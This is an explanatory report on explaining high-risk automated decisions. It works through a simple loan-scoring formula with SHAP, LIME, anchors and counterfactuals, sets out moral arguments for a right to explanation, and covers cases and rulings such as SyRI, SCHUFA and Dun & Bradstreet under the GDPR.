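# Explaining high-risk AI decisions: when complete and meaningful explanations are possible

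## What does it mean to explain an AI decision?

Banks, employers, welfare offices, hospitals and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help make decisions about people. Such a system is usually built around a model, a mathematical function that takes facts about a person, such as income or blood pressure, and returns a score, a probability or a category. A computer typically works out the details of that function from records of past cases, and the result is often too complex for anyone to follow. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research on making the outputs of these systems understandable to people.

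Not every output needs explaining. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) gives ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples of systems that don't need to explain their outputs, either because a bad result has no significant consequences or because the system has been tested in practice long enough to be trusted. Leaving a high-risk decision unexplained is harder to justify. In this report, a high-risk decision is one that seriously affects a person's rights, health, safety, income or liberty, though legal definitions vary. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) mentions loans, places on graduate programmes and invitations to job interviews. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute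 NIST, includes medical diagnoses and recommended jail sentences among its examples.

Welfare offices make such decisions too. *Better Together?* (2024), a study of how novices use explanations of AI, gave its participants the fictional case of Harald G., a 49-year-old waiter who has had a knee operation, been unemployed for long periods and cared for his mother for years. The system places him in the lowest of three groups, for people with an employment score under 25%, so he gets stabilising support instead of courses and further training. He can correct the data the system holds about him, but he cannot appeal.

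Harald is the affected person, the one the decision is about. The deployer is the office that uses the system, and the provider is the firm that builds it. They and others may want explanations for different purposes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, name three aims for the affected person: to understand why the decision was made, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a better result next time. An official or a doctor must decide whether to act on the system's recommendation. The doctor may wonder, for instance, whether the prediction would change if the patient's blood pressure were lower. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, want explanations to answer questions of this kind. Auditors care more about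 whether the system follows the rules across all patients than about any one patient, and a court may have to judge whether a particular decision was lawful.

### A small loan example

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula:

**Score = 20 + income (in thousands of euros) − 8 × missed payments + 2 × years in the job**

The bank lends to anyone who scores 60 or more. One applicant earns €32,000, has missed one payment and has been in her job for three years. She scores 50, so the bank refuses her. The average applicant would get the loan.

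| | Applicant | Points | Average applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 20 | | 20 |
| Income (€ thousands) | 32 | 32 | 36 | 36 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −8 | 0.5 | −4 |
| Years in the job | 3 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| **Score** | | **50** | | **62** |

The formula is invented and far simpler than most real credit models. This makes it useful for testing explanations, because anyone can check by hand whether a statement about it is true.

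### Complete, meaningful and faithful

A complete explanation includes every factor and step that affected the decision. For the loan, it needs only the formula, the cut-off of 60, the applicant's three numbers and the sum. If a loan officer could have overruled the score, the explanation has to cover that step as well, because a decision can involve more than a model's output. A meaningful explanation is one that its recipient can understand and use for the purpose at hand. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives some affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". The loan explanation is both complete and meaningful, at least for an applicant who is comfortable with simple arithmetic.

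With bigger models, an explanation can be complete without being meaningful. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explaining Explanations* that a perfectly complete explanation of a neural network is always possible, by revealing every mathematical operation and every parameter (the numbers the network learned in training). But ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and carries out about 10 billion operations on a single image. Someone who read one parameter a second without sleeping would need about nineteen months, and would probably still know no more about why the network classified a picture as a beagle. According to Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, even a plain weighted sum like the bank's formula is too much for most readers to understand once hundreds or thousands of inputs matter, although they can inspect every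 weight.

An explanation can also be useful while leaving nearly everything out. "Your missed payment lowered your score by eight points" is true, and the applicant can use it, for example to check whether she really missed one, though it omits her income and her job. Most everyday explanations are like this. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people rarely if ever expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes, with some bias, and tend to ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't mention the alternative.

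Contrastive questions are often easier to answer because they only require the difference between two cases. *Explainable AI* (2017) says that an explanation can therefore be complete without anyone knowing all the causes. Suppose the refused applicant has a colleague with the same income who also missed one payment, but who has been in the job for nine years, scores 62 and got a loan. The colleague's six extra years in the job are then the entire answer to "why him and not me?" This completeness is weaker than the kind defined above because it is relative to a question, but it may be all that the person asking wants.

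Longer explanations are sometimes better. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describes a qualitative study by Kulesza and colleagues, who varied how sound ("nothing but the truth") and how complete ("the whole truth") a recommendation system's explanations were. Completeness mattered for building an accurate picture of how the system worked. In another study in the same review, about predicting house prices, longer explanations made a model harder for people to simulate. The findings are mixed and neither setting is high-risk, so they hardly settle how much explanation a refused applicant should get. Much also depends on the audience. Phillips and colleagues describe a neuroscience professor who gives a colleague every technical detail of a finding but gives family and friends a much simpler version.

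The simple version must not mislead. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. If the bank told the applicant that she had asked for too large a loan, she would probably believe it, but the explanation would be unfaithful because the formula has no input for the size of the loan. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a persuasive but unfaithful explanation for the model's reasoning. They think this may be the worst case because it has legal consequences. People cannot detect an unfaithful explanation by judging how good it looks, because those who need an explanation do not already know how the model works.

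An explanation can be faithful but incomplete, like the sentence about the missed payment. For complex models, though, faithfulness and completeness are linked, because an explanation that is simpler than the model loses information and will probably misdescribe the model somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure faithfulness by degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to win people's trust with a simplified description whose limits they cannot understand. They think systems should let users move between simple and more detailed descriptions.

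### The model, the output and the add-on explanation

"Explain the AI" can mean explaining the model or explaining one of its outputs. Researchers call a description of how the model treats anyone a global explanation, and an account of a single result, such as the applicant's 50, a local explanation. For the loan formula, the global explanation also gives you the local one, since you can put in any person's numbers and follow the sum. But knowing everything about why this applicant scored 50 would not let an auditor work out how the bank treats someone with four missed payments. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws a related but wider distinction in *What goes into an explanation?* between outcome-based explanations of a particular decision and process-based ones, which cover how an organisation governed the system through its design and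 use.

The loan formula is an interpretable model because a person can follow it from input to output. So are small decision trees, which reach a result through a series of simple tests. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of such a model is the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg warn, however, that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be checked. A black-box model is one whose workings a person cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. People usually get a post-hoc explanation for these models, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Many of these methods work by sending the model inputs and observing its outputs, without any knowledge of its internal workings.

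### Four post-hoc explanations of one refusal

No one needs a post-hoc method to explain a three-term sum, but suppose the bank hides its formula and only lets software query it. Four widely used post-hoc methods would then produce the following results, which we can check against the true formula.

**SHAP**, from Lundberg and Lee's paper, is a feature attribution method: it gives each input (each "feature") a share of the credit or blame for the output. The shares are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. The calculation starts from the model's average output, 62, and reveals the applicant's features one at a time, noting how much the expected score moves at each step. Since the size of a step can depend on which features came before it, SHAP averages over every possible order. For a feature *j* out of *d* features, the share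 is

φ(j) = Σ over J of [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

Here J runs over every set of features that does not contain *j*, and |J| is the number of features in J. In the version Günther and colleagues study, v(J) is the model's average output when the features in J have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do among applicants in general. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in J come before *j*.

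Take income. Revealing it first moves the expected score from 62 to 58. Revealing it after the missed payment moves the score from 58 to 54. The change is −4 either way, because the formula simply adds its terms up. For any such model, if the features vary independently, Lundberg and Lee show that the calculation shrinks to the weight times the distance from the average:

- Income: 1 × (32 − 36) = −4
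- Missed payments: −8 × (1 − 0.5) = −4
- Years in the job: 2 × (3 − 5) = −4

Together, the three shares account for the full drop in the score from 62 to 50. If the bank counted missed payments only against people on low incomes, the order of the features would matter, and SHAP would split the joint effect between the two features. Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only additive way of dividing up the score that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the output, a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

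The −4 for the missed payment compares her with an average applicant, who has half a missed payment. Without the missed payment, she would have gained eight points, not the four that the −4 might suggest. If the average were zero missed payments, the same formula would give her −8.

**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, around one case. The software generates variations on the case, runs the black box on each, and fits the simple model to the results, giving more weight to the variations closest to the original. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates the real model f on cases weighted by their closeness π, and Ω penalises complexity. In the paper's medical example,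 a model predicts flu, and LIME shows the doctor that sneezing and headache counted for the prediction while the absence of fatigue counted against it. For the loan, the software might try an applicant with an income of 31, one missed payment and four years in the job (score 51), then one with 34, no missed payments and three years (score 60). If LIME works directly on the three numbers, the fit recovers the true weights of 1, −8 and 2, but only because the formula is already a weighted sum. With a more complex model, the fit is accurate only near the original case, at best, and a user who asks for no more than two features will lose one of the three even in the loan example.

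**Anchors** are rules that almost guarantee a particular output for the cases they fit. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed them in *Anchors*, partly because a LIME explanation leaves its reader unsure which other cases it applies to. For example, the word "not" counts towards a positive verdict in "not bad", and a reader might wrongly assume it does the same in "not good". An anchor's precision is the share of cases fitting the rule that get the same output, and the paper sets the minimum at 95%. Its coverage is the share of all cases that the rule fits. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, testing candidates on sampled cases until the precision is high enough. For the refused applicant, a candidate might be "income of at most €32,000 and at least one missed payment". Everyone who fits it scores below 60 unless they have been in their job for at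 least eight years, so the rule passes if such people make up no more than 5% of those it fits. Adding "and less than eight years in the job" makes refusal certain, but the rule then fits fewer people. Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on a model of 400 decision trees that predicted which loans would go bad, and found that a credit score of 649 or less was enough for a "bad loan" verdict. On a similar model of re-arrest after prison, one anchor included being male and black, so they said the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail.

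**Counterfactual explanations** give a change in the inputs, ideally the smallest possible, that would have changed the outcome with everything else fixed. The standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, is a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have been enough. In this report's loan example, an income of €42,000 would have been enough, and so would eight years in the job. Removing the missed payment alone would not, since that raises the applicant's score only to 58, but with one more year in the job as well she would have reached 60. The formula doesn't determine which of these changes is smallest, because somebody first has to decide how many thousand euros are equivalent to a year of work or a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues think it will often be more helpful to give several counterfactuals than to look for the single closest one.

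All four results are true of the same formula, but they seem to conflict on how much the missed payment mattered. SHAP gives it exactly as much weight as her income and her job. LIME gives it by far the largest weight, though that weight is per missed payment, while the weight for income is per thousand euros. The counterfactuals make it look the least important, because it is the only one of the three inputs that could not have got her the loan if changed alone. The shorter anchor includes it but leaves out her job. The results are compatible because each method addresses a different question: how she differs from the average applicant, how the score responds to small changes, what would have got her the loan, and what was enough to get her refused. None of them is "the" explanation of the refusal. The counterfactuals are the most useful to an applicant who plans to try again. If she believes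 that the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake, she needs to know that it counted and that correcting it would still leave her two points short. She would have to ask the bank why it deducts eight points for a missed payment or sets the threshold at 60.

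## Why should people be given an explanation?

Explanations take time and effort, so people don't expect them for every decision. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) give the example of new medical graduates, who have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues. Experienced doctors don't, because they make fewer mistakes and their time is worth more. The group looked at American law and custom and found that society generally expects an explanation when the decision affected someone other than the decision-maker, it would be useful to know about a mistake, and there is some reason to suspect one. For example, a gambler doesn't have to explain a bet to the casino, but an investor who loses a client's money may well have to explain the decision to the client.

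The last condition is a problem for the refused loan applicant, who may need the explanation to find out that the bank made a mistake. Further arguments are needed to show that the bank should explain its decision to every applicant, including those with no grounds for suspicion. *Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) collects such arguments from the law, where officials give reasons for everything from traffic tickets to court rulings. It sorts the benefits of giving reasons by who receives them. The affected person gets respect and due process, the decision-maker makes better decisions, and the wider system gains authority.

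### Respect and due process

People can think and act on reasons, and an official who announces a result without giving reasons signals that discussion is unwelcome. This argument applies even when an explanation cannot change the outcome. Supreme courts, for example, publish their reasons although nobody can appeal their rulings. Harald G., the waiter in the fictional welfare case, cannot appeal either, but on this view the office still owes him its reasons for not offering him training.

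Respect isn't always a decisive reason to explain a decision, though. American juries don't have to explain their verdicts, even when these send people to prison. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, one justification is that public accountability could push jurors towards popular but legally wrong verdicts. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt whether a machine-generated explanation can show respect, since a machine doesn't acknowledge anything. But the bank chose to use the formula, and its staff can acknowledge the applicant by telling her why missed payments count. Sending her a SHAP chart that nobody at the bank has read does this poorly, even if its numbers are right.

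The argument from due process is more practical. Due process is the legal principle that an authority must give people notice and a hearing before it infringes their basic rights. Someone who doesn't know the reasons for a decision can't tell what evidence to dispute or which witnesses to call. Reasons also help people judge whether an appeal is worth the money and effort, and they give the court a record to examine. Reasons serve these purposes only if there is somebody to appeal to.

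### Knowing the rules

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and used its ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the fired teachers could find no one to explain why they had been dismissed. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it couldn't explain.

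Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses this case to argue for a moral right to explanation that doesn't depend on any statute. In her account, a right limits what decision-makers may do. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. She calls the interest behind the right to explanation *informed self-advocacy*, which is the ability to influence what the rules are, plan one's life around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. It matters most in institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them.

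People need two kinds of explanation for this. To influence a rule or complain about how an official applied it, they need a *normative* explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for it. The bank might say that it deducts eight points for a missed payment because customers who have missed a payment default more often. To plan ahead, people need a *causal* explanation of what generally leads to the outcomes that the rules reward, such as which habits make borrowers more likely to repay. Vredenburgh prefers this to a list of the model's inputs, partly because it encourages people to become better borrowers instead of just improving the numbers that the bank looks at. Neither explanation covers why this applicant scored 50, so the right Vredenburgh argues for is a right to something rather different from what SHAP, LIME or a counterfactual provides.

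Could people make do with less than an explanation, such as evidence of unfairness? Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh thinks most people in Behm's position who didn't have a lawyer for a father would not have complained, because they wouldn't have known the test was objectionable.

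The cost test is the hardest to meet. An explanation that most people can follow may be too crude to act on, only experts can use a detailed one, and tailoring explanations to each person would cost institutions too much. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions provide a high-level description of their rules, along with free experts who help people use it. She cites Indiana's attempt to automate welfare eligibility decisions. Claimants got "failure to cooperate" notices and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing.

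A high-level description of a complex model may be good enough even if it gets parts of the model wrong. *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024), a blog post from Cardiff University, gives the example of a driver who says that the engine died because he forgot to press the clutch. His account would mislead only if the mechanical details it omits changed what he should do next time. Where no description is accurate enough, Vredenburgh would forbid a system that imposes serious harms or withholds something people have a right to, if they cannot find out how to comply with its rules. For benefits that people compete for, such as jobs, she would accept vaguer explanations as long as they leave all candidates equally well placed.

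Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No Right to an Explanation*, are more sceptical. They accept that explanations sometimes matter but consider a general right to them often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Vredenburgh similarly concedes that where there are few routes to a good job or education, it may be better to create more routes than to give everyone detailed advice on how to compete for the existing ones.

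### Mistakes, discrimination and better decisions

An explanation of how a system works in general can be enough to reveal mistakes in individual cases. One of Vredenburgh's examples is an Australian government algorithm that sent people debt notices for welfare they had supposedly not been entitled to. It spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. A farm worker might earn A$26,000 in the first six months, then have no work and claim benefits for the other six. Her average income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the algorithm would count her as earning that amount while she claimed. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the system had processed their own file.

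Discrimination can be hard to spot from the explanation of a single decision. A candidate who learns that she was rejected because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. Some discrimination shows up only in statistics covering many people. In the United States, an employer whose hiring statistics show a troubling pattern has to justify its practice. An auditor can also change only the race recorded in an application and see whether the output changes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that leaving race out of the data doesn't prevent discrimination, because a model can reconstruct race from details such as shopping habits. They want companies to collect data on race so that it can be used to check for discrimination. The need to detect discrimination is therefore a better reason for explaining systems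 to auditors and courts than for explaining single decisions to the people affected.

Many legal scholars believe that having to give reasons improves decisions. Writing reasons down makes officials and judges slow down, exposes gaps in their thinking and discourages them from acting on motives they would not want to admit. Judges sometimes find that they cannot justify in writing a ruling they initially favoured. The claim is plausible, but Wasserman Rozen and colleagues support it mainly with legal scholarship, not experiments. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that the need to explain can also make decisions worse, for instance if someone passes over the best option for one that is easier to defend.

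Much of this benefit disappears with AI, because a post-hoc explanation has no effect on the output. The bank's formula deducts eight points for a missed payment whether or not anyone runs SHAP. A duty to explain could still improve the formula before the bank uses it, if someone there had to defend equating one missed payment with €8,000 of income. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that explanations might influence developers and deployers in this way, but they want evidence.

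They think XAI is much better at strengthening an institution's authority, and this worries them. People may trust a system more because it comes with explanations, even if the explanations are poor and the system doesn't deserve that trust. Giving reasons makes an institution accountable only if someone outside it can check them.

### The Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI

In the Netherlands, even a court could not check SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a system the government used to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), municipalities, the tax authority and other public bodies could ask the minister of social affairs to combine their files. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, property, debts, education and pensions, and the court found it hard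 to imagine any personal data that did not qualify.

An agency merged the files, replaced the names with codes and ran the data through a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for less likely ones, and flagged anyone whose total reached a cut-off. The agency restored the names of the people flagged and sent their data to government analysts, who decided which cases were worth investigating. The minister issued a "risk report" on each of these people and kept it for up to two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it. A report could not be the only basis for a penalty, but the court held that it significantly affected the person's private life.

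The state announced each project in the Government Gazette, but it had no duty to tell people that it had reported them. People could ask whether the register contained a report on them, but they had to think of asking. The model, the warning signs and the data used in each project were secret. Parliament had seen only a few examples of warning signs, such as a person with several lock-up garages who registers multiple vehicles in a short time.

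A coalition of civil society groups sued the state. The state replied that SyRI only compared existing facts using "a simple decision tree" and did not learn by itself. If that was true, SyRI may have been about as easy to explain as the bank's loan formula. It was a black box because the state kept it secret, arguing that citizens who knew the warning signs could adjust their behaviour. The secrecy also prevented the court from verifying the state's claim that the system was simple.

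In its ruling of 5 February 2020, the court accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing need and that the state should use new technology for it. But Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits interference with private life only if it is necessary and proportionate, and the court could not establish whether SyRI met that test without insight into the model. It was difficult to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report. People whom SyRI had not flagged were affected too, since they could not know whether the state had processed their data properly. The state had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the court saw a risk that the model would make links based on bias, for example against people who were poor or had an immigrant background. The state pointed out that analysts removed false hits, but the court considered this insufficient because the way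 they made the final selection was also secret.

The court also objected that no independent body reviewed beforehand whether a project needed all its data. It declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect, but refused to order the state to disclose the risk models, partly because the claimants could seek disclosure through an administrative court.

The harm the judges identified was that SyRI let the state intrude on people's private lives in a way that nobody outside could check. That would have been a problem even if the model were accurate. The judges were reviewing legislation, not the case of someone whom SyRI had wrongly accused, and they did not find that the system discriminated. The court left room for legal safeguards other than disclosure to compensate for a lack of insight into the system.

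### Is testing enough?

Testing might be such a safeguard. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that medicine often relies on it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Trials showed that these drugs work. But medical theories are often incomplete, and doctors have adopted treatments that made sense in theory and later failed in trials. London concludes that when causal knowledge is this unreliable, verifying that a system is accurate can be more important than explaining how it gets its results.

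This is a strong argument for a doctor deciding whether to use a diagnostic system. Tests can show how often the system is wrong, whether it is wrong more often for some groups of patients, and whether it does better than doctors. If a system that gives no explanations makes fewer serious errors than one that does, most patients would be right to choose it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a duty to explain can rule out the more accurate system.

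But test results describe groups. Suppose the bank proves its formula is right about 95% of applicants. Then it is wrong about 50 in every 1,000, and the refused applicant cannot tell whether she is one of them. If the bank recorded someone else's missed payment under her name, the test results won't help her find out. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out, we cannot use such evidence to assign blame or innocence in a particular decision. The bank would also struggle to prove its 95%, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Drug trials don't have this problem, because researchers also follow the patients who didn't get the drug.

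Accuracy also doesn't make a criterion acceptable. An applicant's postcode might predict defaults fairly well, and people could still reasonably object to being judged by their neighbours' debts. London's comparison with drugs is most convincing when everyone wants the same result. A patient and a doctor both want the patient to recover, and the patient can refuse the drug. But a benefit claimant and a fraud investigator may want different things, and nobody could opt out of SyRI. Even if SyRI had had excellent test results, people with a risk report would not have known from them what they had to answer.

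### Are human decisions explained any better?

Judges, recruiters and doctors don't have to explain every decision either. Young (2022) reports on research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry more about algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide. Psychologists have found that people often don't understand their own decisions.

The classic paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what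 causes their judgements, so they name a plausible cause, as an onlooker might, and are right when the real cause happens to be plausible.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had *not* chosen, and asked for the reasons for the choice. Participants noticed the swap immediately only about 13% of the time. Otherwise they usually justified a choice they had never made, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the wrong face had. These explanations were about as specific and confident as those for real choices. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

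Choices between stockings or faces are trivial, and a judge who spends weeks on a ruling may know more about why she reached it. Still, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) cite evidence that human decisions are opaque to argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. People who ask an official for her reasons want to hear what she believed and was trying to achieve, not what her neurons were doing, so Zerilli and colleagues see little point in demanding an account of a model's inner workings. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces their case to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as humans are, and if so, it is a mistake to demand that it be more transparent.

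The second premise doesn't follow from the first. If officials explain their decisions badly, perhaps they should do better too. A faulty formula can also harm more people than a prejudiced official. A loan officer with a hidden prejudice harms the people who come to her desk, and a colleague might treat them fairly, but a bank that relies on a faulty formula makes the same mistake with every applicant. If other banks buy the formula, those applicants may have nowhere else to borrow.

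Doshi-Velez and colleagues see different strengths and weaknesses in how people and AI systems explain decisions. People can explain a decision afterwards, even if nobody planned for it, but they may be inaccurate or give in to social pressure. An AI system is not subject to this pressure and can repeat a decision exactly, but only if its designers stored the necessary data. They must also make sure that the system can express its reasons in terms people understand. For now, the group wants AI systems to provide an explanation wherever the law would require one from a human, so that no one can use software to avoid accountability.

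People can also respond to objections. The applicant could tell a loan officer that she missed the payment because she was in hospital, and the officer might reconsider. The formula has no input for hospital stays. A chatbot could discuss the hospital stay with the applicant, but unless it can change the decision, the conversation won't help her much. Nisbett and Wilson's findings cast doubt on whether the officer knows what caused the first decision, but they don't show that the officer can't listen and change her mind.

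Those experiments were about causes, but people often want a justification. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a company that lays off staff. It explains the layoffs by saying it no longer needs the workers, and justifies them by adding that a recession has reduced demand. A justification can be good even if the person giving it is wrong about what led her to the decision. For example, an appeal court can check whether a judge's written reasons support her ruling without knowing what went on in her head.

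A good justification can hide a bad cause. A manager who rejects a candidate for being black can say that the candidate lacked experience, and no one can rerun the manager's decision with a white candidate who is identical in every other way. This is often possible with a model, so it makes sense to demand a fuller account of what caused a decision from AI than from people. The deployer has to provide the justification. The formula shows that a missed payment lowers the score by eight points, but someone at the bank has to say why that is fair, just as they would if a loan officer had made the decision.

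## What must an explanation contain by law?

Laws that entitle people to an explanation of an automated decision usually require a meaningful explanation, not a complete one. In the EU, the most important is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Organisations may still make such decisions if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also lets the person ask for "meaningful information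 about the logic involved".

Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which courts use to interpret the regulation but which isn't binding by itself. Legal scholars therefore disagreed about whether a right to explanation existed. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the GDPR would effectively create one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that people could demand only a general description of how a system works, not the reasons for a particular decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, arguing that information is meaningful only if people can use it to exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

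It was also unclear who had to explain the decision when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights, arguing that the bank had made the decision. On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating a score automatically is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, only the bank would have had to explain the score, and it lacked the information to do so.

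The bank in the loan example calculates its own score, so it has both. If it automatically refuses everyone who scores below 60, Article 22 applies. If a loan officer seriously considers each case and can overrule the score, the decision may not count as solely automated, and the applicant may lose her right to information about the logic.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The Court of Justice settled most of the dispute about the right to explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The firm went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told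 her.

The firm had given CK only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019, an Austrian court found this insufficient, and its decision became final. The firm still provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, considered the matter closed. CK sued again. By then there were clear signs that the information was wrong as well as incomplete. The score she had received suggested very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

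The Vienna court asked an expert what the firm should disclose to CK. The expert wanted her to get the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data received the same value. Together, these are roughly what a complete explanation contains. The firm would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much.

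The judges decided that "meaningful" combines the senses of its equivalents in other languages, which variously suggest useful, relevant, important or easy to understand. They also considered the purpose of the information, which is to let people express a view on an automated decision or contest it. People cannot do either unless they understand the reasons for the decision, so they have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form.

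The standard therefore concerns both content and form. CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the firm used and how it used them (Court of Justice press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The firm cannot use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. On form, the Court held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough.

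The Court thus did not require the "exhaustive explanation" it had been asked about. But the words "actually applied" mean that the explanation has to be faithful, in this report's terms, even if it is incomplete. If the firm's real assessment of CK differed from the score it sent her, the firm has to explain the difference. A bank that made up a reason would also fail this standard, however convincing and readable its letter.

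The judges also suggested that a national court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and a single one might not be enough. An applicant who is told, truthfully, that she would have got the loan with an income of €42,000 still doesn't know that the bank also counted a missed payment, and the judgment requires that she can find out which data the bank used.

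It is still somewhat unclear whether the recipient can check what she is told. The Vienna court had proposed that information should count as meaningful only if CK could verify it, but the Court of Justice did not adopt this test. CK can use her separate right of access to see her data and credit profile. If the firm claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. But she is not automatically entitled to the expert's list. Metikoš (2025), who annotated the judgment for a Dutch law journal, has called it a "Pyrrhic victory" for contesting AI decisions.

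### How much detail is enough?

"Procedure and principles" is still rather vague for a bank that has to explain a decision. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) published more detailed draft guidance in April 2026. *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes two kinds of explanation that the AP expects. An organisation should give everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision, that covers the categories of data it may use and their overall weight. It should give anyone who asks afterwards a specific explanation that covers the data that counted in their case, the essential elements of the algorithm, and how the data relate to the result. The essential elements include the weight of each factor in that decision and intermediate steps such as scores.

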